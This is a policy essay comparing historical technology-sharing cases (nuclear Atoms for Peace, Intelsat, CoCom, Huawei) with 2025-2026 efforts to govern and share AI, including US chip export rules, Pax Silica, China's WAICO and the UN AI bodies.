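Governments have shared powerful technologies both before and after setting rules for them. The United States began supplying nuclear reactors to other countries about 15 years before a treaty governed them, but it agreed on rules for satellite communications before the first commercial satellite flew. Western countries traded with China without first requiring political change, and many governments let Huawei build their mobile networks before deciding which suppliers to trust.

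### Nuclear energy

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers should share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs by then. Under the Atoms for Peace programme that followed, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, and other suppliers soon competed for the same customers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, began work in 1957, but some early deals relied on little more than the buyer's promise. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it, on condition that India use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion.

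Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. Some of this pattern could arise because governments that secretly want a bomb have good reason to ask for civilian help first.

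Fuhrmann's article drew several replies, including one from Matthew Kroenig in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's research focuses on a narrower danger, sensitive help such as equipment for extracting plutonium. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller, a later critic, looked at power stations instead of agreements and calculated how often countries started a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000.

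| What counts as a nuclear energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

These rates come from only about 15 starts, four of them in countries that had a power reactor or were building one, so one more or one fewer would change the comparison. Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for differences such as wealth and industry, and found no clear link in any. He acknowledges that the tests are limited in what they can detect because starts are so rare.

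Miller argues that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb easier to build but also harder to hide, because foreign suppliers and inspectors visit the sites and intelligence agencies know where to look. A country that gets part of its electricity from imported nuclear fuel also has more to lose from sanctions. The United States strengthened this leverage in 1978 by refusing nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and other major suppliers did the same in 1992.

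Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, so they received some know-how without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. Miller leaves out research reactors, and India's bomb came from one. Together, the two studies suggest that sharing knowledge is riskier than providing a service the supplier can inspect and cut off.

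Competition between suppliers made the problem worse. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that buyers played suppliers off against each other to get looser terms, until the United States and the Soviet Union began to regulate the market together. Seven states acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, and only two between 1975 and 1990. After 1990, one state acquired it and one gave it up. Regulation may not explain the whole decline, because the countries that wanted the bomb most had probably built it first. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit what other countries could sell even though they were rivals, and Gheorghe expects such agreement to be harder in a world with several great powers.

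The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other signatories agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory because it turned five countries' temporary lead into a permanent legal privilege and set no deadline for them to disarm. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so those without nuclear weapons lost the bargaining power that a renewal vote would have given them.

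Nearly every country has joined anyway, so unequal rules can last if the weaker side gets something in return. A similar treaty for AI would presumably make the United States and China the privileged states, and it would have to regulate a technology whose peaceful and military uses are much harder to separate. A nuclear power station can't explode like a bomb, but a model that helps a nurse in Nairobi may also be able to find flaws in a hospital's software.

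### Satellites

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite telephone network alone. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the country, was already planning one, but the federal government preferred an international project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, which AT&T had little commercial reason to serve.

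In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia created Intelsat, eight months before its first satellite flew. Members invested in the project and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the project's inventions. Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but the most important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. American officials kept developing countries out of the first negotiations because they expected them to demand one vote per country.

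In return for so much early control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40%, ended an American company's management of the system, and let any member of the UN's telecommunications agency join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty differs mainly in that its five privileged states never agreed to a date when their privilege would end.

Poorer countries also gained from a technical decision. AT&T was developing satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations to track them. The US government pushed for satellites that stay above one spot on Earth, which could use simpler, cheaper stations. Intelsat also had to charge every country the same price, so when competition in rich countries forced prices down, they fell in poor countries too. Support from rich members later faded, and Intelsat became a private company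 in 2001.

Forethought, a research organisation, recommends Intelsat as a model if governments decide to build AGI jointly. It likes the speed of the interim deal and that it gave allies some real influence without requiring the United States to give up its lead. It accepts that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did, that private companies now lead its development, and that the United States needs its allies' chip factories more than it needed their help with satellites.

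Two further differences weaken the comparison. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, began only in 1971 and stayed small, whereas China already has models close to the American ones. A member that obtained a copy of an AI project's finished model could also leave the project and keep using the model, but Intelsat's members could not quickly make their own copy of a satellite.

### Trade with China and the limits on it

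China began opening its economy to foreign trade and investment in 1978, under Deng Xiaoping. Western governments mostly did not make political reform a condition of trade. President Bill Clinton tied China's terms of trade with the United States to human rights in 1993 but dropped the link a year later, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Output per person grew more than twentyfold in the 40 years after 1978, and the World Bank estimates that nearly 800 million people escaped extreme poverty. The Communist Party kept sole power throughout. It sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989 and abolished the presidential term limit in 2018.

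Patel cites this history in favour of spreading AI. He does not claim that trade made China freer, but argues that isolation might not have done so either, since North Korea is isolated and authoritarian. This is a sensible reply to the view that withholding technology will bring down a dictatorship. South Korea and Taiwan also grew rich through trade under authoritarian governments, and both became democracies, so trade seems compatible with a country either staying authoritarian or becoming democratic.

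It is hard to say how much of China's growth came from Western engagement. Some of the early gains came from letting families farm their own plots, which needed no foreign partner. But exports, foreign investment and imported know-how clearly mattered later, and without them many people would have stayed poor for longer. The growth also paid for a modern army, a large surveillance system and the AI companies that Amodei now wants to hold back. People who care mostly about the balance of power may therefore not count engagement a success, even though it helped raise Chinese living standards.

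Amodei did not dispute the history when Patel raised it. He hopes that AI will make dictatorship obsolete, as he thinks industrialisation did to feudalism. Patel asked whether it might make democracy obsolete instead, and Amodei agreed that "it could go either way". One weakness in the analogy is that a textile factory makes people richer without doing much to help the government watch them, while AI could do both. China also took decades to become a technological rival, which gave other countries time to adjust.

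Western engagement had limits even during the Cold War. From 1950, the United States and its allies ran CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear equipment and advanced industrial goods that they would not freely sell to communist countries, and any member could veto an exception. They treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain stopped applying the stricter rules. In the 1980s, they relaxed the rules for China, which they saw as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and traded widely with it, but still withheld their most sensitive technology. Amodei similarly proposes to sell cures but withhold chips.

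CoCom slowed the Soviet Union without stopping it. Soviet-bloc engineers copied IBM's System/360 computer, announced in 1964, but did not start producing their version until the early 1970s. Central planning would probably have held back Soviet computing in any case, so it is unclear how much of the delay CoCom caused. Enforcement also failed at times. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied machine tools and controls that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and no member has a veto under the arrangement that replaced it.

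Export controls on chips resemble CoCom quite closely, because few companies can make the chips or the machines used to produce them. Controls on models do not, because a thief with a model's parameters needs only somewhere to store the file and enough chips to run it, whereas Soviet engineers who had an IBM computer still needed years and factories to reproduce it.

### Huawei's networks

In the 2000s and 2010s, Huawei sold mobile network equipment cheaply, often with Chinese state credit, when most governments had no rules about who could supply it. Australia barred the company from its 5G networks in 2018. Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the outer parts of its networks. But in July, after American sanctions threatened the company's supply of chips, Britain told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they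 had by the end of 2027. The government expected its decisions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

The United States had much less Huawei equipment, most of it in small rural networks. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help carriers remove it, along with equipment from ZTE. Approved costs came to nearly $5 billion, and Congress did not cover the $3 billion shortfall until December 2024. Removal is slow because crews have to replace equipment mast by mast while keeping the network running. New 5G equipment often depends on older 4G equipment from the same maker, so an operator may have to replace both.

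These governments were mostly paying to protect against possible future harm. British inspectors who examined Huawei's software found serious engineering faults, but did not blame the Chinese state for them. Even with the later expense, buying from Huawei was not necessarily a mistake, because customers had years of cheaper service in the meantime. A rule adopted before the networks were built would have avoided most of that expense, but it could also have left some villages without a signal for longer. The choice is harder for poorer countries such as Kenya, which cannot count on its parliament having $3 billion available.

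Data centres and camera networks would be similarly slow to replace. Models are easy to replace, but no government can recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Access in exchange for verified commitments

Intelsat and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both gave countries access to a technology in return for accepting shared rules, and inspectors check that members of the treaty comply. Several recent proposals would do something similar with AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that leading states could share: the resources for building AI, such as compute and training; access to finished models; and money from AI profits or taxes. Countries could be required to follow safety rules to receive any of these. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer money or monitored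 access to its best models to win international agreements. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines sharing money and technology with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Other proposals add penalties for staying out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a certification scheme in which certified states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and some shares. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

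Most countries' shares would be small. The United States would hold 52%, and all countries in good standing would divide 10%, half of it equally and half by population. If 150 countries with 6 billion people qualified, Kenya, with about 57 million, would get roughly 0.08%. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year, that would come to about $14 a year per Kenyan. Kenya would also be far below the 1% investment that brings a board seat. Forethought calls its choice of founding members unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only version Washington would accept.

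Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to sharing schemes in general. One is that markets may spread AI's benefits on their own. When they wrote, sending a million tokens (word fragments) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost $18, about 9% of an average month's output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices were falling fast, so this barrier may not last. Another objection is that rich countries might not pay, since only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Rivalry between the leading powers could also limit what they are willing to share. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) stress how much competition between the United States and China already shapes who receives AI's benefits.

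Sharing could also make AI more dangerous, either by helping people misuse it or by bringing more competitors into the race. The danger depends on what the leader shares. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, which measures how much each side minds losing. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, safety is 25%. A believable promise to share the profits might cut enmity to 0.4 and raise safety to 50%. But if the leader also shared technology that halved its lead, safety would fall back to 25%. This favours giving a rival money or medicines rather than the means to build frontier models. The objection hardly applies to a Kenyan clinic, because Kenya is not in the race.

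The remaining objection is that suppliers could coerce the countries that depend on them. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. A 1978 American law then required India to accept inspections that the original deal had not included. India refused, the United States stopped deliveries, and France took over in 1982. The United States had a reasonable motive, because India had tested a nuclear device since the original deal. But a foreign AI supplier could change its terms in the same way for any country that builds its hospitals around the service. Verification would therefore have to bind the supplier too, for example through a fixed notice period or an outside body that decides whether a country has broken the rules.

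*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in the "sovereign AI" packages that foreign companies sell to governments. It compares them with twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land. The comparison is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, because AI companies offer technology the host country lacks, whereas oil companies came for a resource it already had. The paper recommends measuring how much technology such deals actually transfer.

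Any condition on access also faces a moral objection. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, wherever they were born and whether or not they helped create it. They recall the London family of surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free. If people have such a claim, a leading state has no right to withhold a malaria drug because the patient's government refused an inspection. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also say that human rights limit how people may use a technology, and they would restrict AI that helps authoritarian states spy on people. Their view leaves room for conditions on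 large data centres or frontier models, but much less for conditions on medicines.

Any conditions on sharing AI have to be checkable. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, notes that Cold War arms agreements usually covered a single type of weapon or delivery system but included thorough verification. For AI, chips are the easiest to count, and large data centres are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines how control over compute could help enforce international rules and expose secret training runs. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check what kind of work customers run on shared machines, though this would also let a foreign company see what a ministry is doing.

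Software is also easy to copy, which is a bigger problem because it weakens the threat behind the bargain. Suppose continued access to chips and models is worth 100 units to a country, and breaking the rules is worth 30. If the penalty for getting caught is losing access, the country has reason to comply as long as the chance of detection is above 30%. Now suppose it has already downloaded an open-weight model that provides 80 of those 100 units. It would then lose only 20 units if it were cut off, so even certain detection would not deter it. Nuclear suppliers had more leverage because a power station needs new fuel every year or two, whereas a downloaded model keeps working as long as there are chips to run it.

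Conditions can therefore work for chips, cloud services and models that stay on the developer's servers, as long as these are clearly better than what anyone can download. Whether they work also depends on what other suppliers require. India found another source of fuel for Tarapur, and a government that disliked Washington's terms for AI could turn to a Chinese open-weight model that comes with no inspections. The superpowers gained control of the nuclear market only after they agreed on what they would stop others from selling.

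## American, Chinese and United Nations programmes since 2025

The United States and China have not agreed on which AI technology they will stop others from selling, although the superpowers eventually reached such an agreement on nuclear technology. Each has built its own coalition instead. The United States planned to ration advanced chips by country, dropped the plan, and now offers technology to partners it trusts. China founded an organisation that any state can join and promotes models that anyone can download. The United Nations has two new bodies that can study and discuss AI but cannot regulate it.

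### Rationing chips by country

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide system of limits on AI chips. It revised the existing controls on advanced chips and added a new one on the parameters of AI models.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. American companies could sell almost freely to 18 close allies, such as Japan, Britain and Germany, and almost nothing to China, Russia and the other countries under American arms embargoes. All other countries, including Kenya, India, Brazil, Poland, Singapore and Israel, were in the middle tier, and the rule capped the computing power each could buy.

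The cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for the three years from 2025 to 2027. One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, counts as about 15,800 units, so a middle-tier country could buy roughly 50,000 of them. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. Kenya's full allowance would have needed about 70 megawatts, more than the 44-megawatt site at Tatu City but only 7% of what Olkaria was meant to draw.

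Kenya could have gone beyond the cap in several ways. Each buyer could have ordered up to about 1,700 chips a year without their counting towards the cap, which would be plenty for a university or a group of hospitals. The government could have doubled the cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. An approved American cloud company such as Microsoft could also have placed up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in a single middle-tier country, outside the cap. But Olkaria at full size would have held some 700,000 chips, so Microsoft would have needed 10 million worldwide to fill it within the 7% limit.

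Most poor countries would have run out of money and electricity long before they reached the cap on chips. The cap mattered more to India and the Gulf states, which could afford to exceed it.

The rule's controls on models applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a new duty for cloud companies, which had to watch for a warning sign when customers trained advanced models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), they were supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export the finished model.

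Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the diplomatic harm of treating dozens of countries as second-tier.

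In January, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate the new administration. This proved right only about China. Because the caps never took effect, we don't know whether they would have stopped China from getting chips or pushed middle-tier countries towards Huawei.

### Selling chips deal by deal

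Older export controls, which stayed in force after the rescission, required licences for China and several dozen other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, but not for Kenya. Countries that needed licences now bargained with the United States instead of being subject to the formula. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The cap would have allowed a tenth of that number over three years. The Emirates could offer investment in the United States and a strategic position. A poorer country on the licence list would have had much less to bargain with, and might have preferred a fixed allowance.

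Policy towards China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to meet the American limits. It reversed that decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department, which had generally refused H200 licences, then began to consider them case by case.

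Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, so American reluctance does not seem to have been the main reason for the low volume.

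Beijing was also restricting imports of the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had begun to admit them one application at a time, and that domestic chips had by then taken over much of the Chinese market. American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 H200s per company, but the companies had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

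Washington next turned to chips outside mainland China. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Some may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole.

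According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), a US rule of 16 November 2026 will, after 90 days, require licences for advanced chips sent to foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to firms in restricted countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that five more countries will need licences.

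This rule affects developing countries in a way the older controls on China did not. Suppose an investor builds a data centre in Kenya and plans to cover its costs by renting half of the capacity to a Chinese firm. The investor would now need Washington's permission for the chips, and the project might not be profitable without that customer. The United States has a good reason for the rule, since a ban on sales achieves little if Chinese firms can rent the same chips, but some of the expense falls on countries the rule does not target.

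The rules are also an odd combination, because Washington is stopping Chinese firms from renting chips while licensing them to own H200s, partly outside China. The administration may want Chinese firms to use only as much American computing power as it has approved. That would make sense as a way to keep China dependent on Nvidia, but it is a different aim from keeping China as far behind as possible.

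### What the United States offers its partners

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump's Executive Order 14320 created in July 2025, backs full-stack AI packages from groups of American companies. If the government picks a package, the companies can seek federal loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and help from American diplomats. This support is a response to the Chinese state credit that paid for Konza. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the programme America's "signature AI diplomacy initiative", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

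Helberg also runs Pax Silica. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. Less than a year before Singapore and Israel became founders, Biden's rule had placed them in its middle tier. India and the Emirates, which joined later, had been in the same tier.

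NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the Pax Silica declaration. Its signatories "encourage efforts" to work together on everything from minerals to frontier models. They seek to build networks and data centres free from control by "countries or entities of concern", and to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no quantities, deadlines or procedure for handling alleged breaches.

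That last omission soon mattered. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June that the European Union had joined. The United States was still restricting Anthropic's two strongest models at the time, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that Washington was signing Europeans up to the coalition while blocking their access to frontier AI. Europe had no clause to invoke, because it is hard to show that a country has broken a promise to "endeavor".

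On the same day in June, 35 countries signed a looser document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories support regulation that favours innovation, hope to expand access to compute, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". They also want both open and closed trusted models, so the statement does not commit them to the closed products that most leading American companies sell.

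The United States has since sought to make these loose promises exclusive. In August, Martina (2026) reported in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories. The draft said that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Martina that the letter was meant to make clear that countries could not belong to both coalitions. Kazakhstan had already joined both.

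The draft was undated, and Martina could not establish when Washington would send it. But the department has since said much the same on the record. In October, Associated Press' *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) quoted the department's view that countries cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision. Under that wording, a country might attend a training course in Shanghai without losing its place in Pax Silica, though nobody has said what counts as substantive.

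The warning is reasonable in that Pax Silica members are supposed to share plans for protecting chips and minerals, and a member that also works closely with China could pass those plans on. But Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026), thinks the United States may lose more than it gains from the letter, because other countries see one side using supply chains as a weapon while the other promotes open technology. Members would also find such pressure easier to accept if they were already getting something substantial in return.

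So far they have received little. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much the government had committed or spent. A second project would use AI to check cargo passing through Panama, with up to $50 million of American money. Its official listing gave the total available funding as $0, though Bureaucracy Times points out that this discrepancy does not prove the money was missing.

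Bean, a friendlier observer, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. He considers the coalition the best way to keep America's technological lead and praises its flexibility, since the United States can strike a different deal with each partner. But he found few tangible results by August. The exceptions included a training scheme with Stanford University and the Panama project, while plans for an industrial park in the Philippines had yet to attract committed partners. He urged the administration to announce real investments before the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026.

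On 15 November ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, and proposed five working groups on subjects such as secure industrial sites and the adoption of advanced AI. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. The European Union and Kazakhstan did not sign. An inner circle of countries with chips, capital or a very large market may be forming.

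The coalition includes almost no African countries. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members in June, none of them in Africa. This follows from the coalition's purpose of securing the inputs needed to build AI. But it means Washington's main AI alliance offers the least to the countries where the case for sharing AI is strongest.

### China's organisation and its open models

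Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, along with a plan for global AI governance that called AI an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In May 2026, Basu wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions. That changed on 16 July, when 29 countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

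Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed at a ceremony on 31 July. Membership had reached 38 by mid-August, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 WAICO members. Thirteen are African, including Kenya, a founding member. The list includes Russia, Iran and Belarus, but also Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Senegal, which hold competitive elections. A Chinese research centre estimates that the members have nearly half of the world's population. Ordinary population figures give about 40%, with China alone making up more than two-fifths of the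 members' total. Pax Silica's members, which include India and the European Union, have about a third of the world's population.

WAICO is a more formal body than Pax Silica. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation, with its headquarters in Shanghai. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC describes three tasks:

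- helping developing countries build their AI skills and get access to the technology;
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it;
- supporting the United Nations in its work on AI.

None of these tasks involves inspecting anyone's AI, setting limits on it or punishing a member. Members had not yet settled the organisation's leadership when SESEC wrote, so nobody knows how much control China will have in practice. China proposed and hosts the organisation and can supply most of the technology, which will give it a lot of influence whatever the voting rules are.

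China already offered training before WAICO existed. China and Zambia lead a group of friends of AI capacity-building, with some 80 countries and UN bodies, which runs seminars and workshops. China has also opened AI centres with Laos and with the BRICS group of emerging economies. Basu accepts that these are real opportunities for the countries involved. A count of training places would not show how useful the training is, because an official who spends two weeks in Shanghai may learn to write better contracts or may only learn to use Alibaba's cloud.

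The larger part of China's offer is cheap models. Semafor calls this "token diplomacy", because China now supplies AI output where it used to supply ports and railways. In August 2026 the head of Hugging Face put China's share of open-model downloads at 41%, according to The Next Web. A study of the year to August 2025 had found about 17%. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting downloads, but China's share has clearly risen.

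Martina reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models for national security reasons. If it imposed them, developing countries would keep the models they had but fall further behind with each new release. Other countries are wary of the United States because it can withdraw technology, and China would then be using the same power.

### The charge of monopoly

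Beijing argues that the United States wants to own AI and keep others dependent on it. President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He also warned against stretching the concept of national security to put one country's safety before everyone else's. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, accused the declaration's ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain.

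American officials have supplied much of the evidence for this charge. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026 that "we want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", from the chips up. The cut-off of Anthropic's models in June gave Beijing a stronger example than officials' speeches had.

"Monopoly" is too strong a word for a market in which Chinese models are the most downloaded open models. American companies publish open-weight models too, and several, including Nvidia, have publicly argued for doing so. China also restricts exports when that serves its interests. Martina notes that China used its near-monopoly on critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war with Trump.

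The State Department replies that Chinese offers are presented as partnerships but lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. Basu objects on political grounds. He thinks Beijing wants the world's AI rules to put state control before individual rights, and that its training and diplomacy both serve that aim.

China's own language gives Basu some support. In a position paper it took to the United Nations in July 2026, China asks countries to respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and their right to choose how they develop technology. Kenya's government could use that principle to resist American pressure, but a government that uses AI to track its opponents could also use it to resist pressure from anyone. Basu does not think most developing countries share the Chinese view, and he recalls that years of Chinese and Russian diplomacy about the internet failed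 to produce full agreement.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, so the panel can warn of a growing danger but not tell governments how to respond.

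The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member, as well as to companies, researchers and campaign groups. It produces a summary of the discussion and may also produce some common understandings, none of them binding. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so they do not cover drone armies or the stability of nuclear deterrence, two of the subjects that most worry Amodei.

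The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. China, by contrast, sponsored a 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building that the Assembly adopted by consensus, and in its 2025 plan it called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Supporting a body that cannot bind anyone lets China look cooperative without committing to much, but it also gives China a hearing that the United States gives up by staying away.

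The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. American representatives argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China's presented low-cost open models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At the AI conference held alongside it, Semafor found a large Chinese delegation, few senior Americans and no heads of the leading American laboratories. Chinese officials and executives were explaining open-source AI to ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia. Microsoft, Google and Meta did attend, so American companies were better represented than the American government.

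A small country can take part in the UN bodies without offending anyone, which is a clear advantage over the two coalitions. The UN bodies also have the only experts in this contest whom neither power appointed. A government that wants to know whether a model is safe to use in hospitals would learn more from a trustworthy panel report than from another declaration. But the report cannot make a supplier fix the model or keep it available.

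### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Axios story *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The channel could be useful if, for example, a swarm of AI agents began attacking Chinese banks from American servers, because Chinese officials would want to hear quickly that nobody in the American government had ordered the attack.

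Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement.

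Even an unwritten promise on military AI would go beyond what Biden and Xi said in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But such a promise would be very hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may be unable to tell a drone that waits for a human's approval from one that does not. Neither government has said what "involved" means, and an officer who approves 200 targets an hour is involved in each decision but has little influence on it.

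The talks took place while Chinese models were close behind American ones, but the two governments have so far agreed only on points that both could easily accept.

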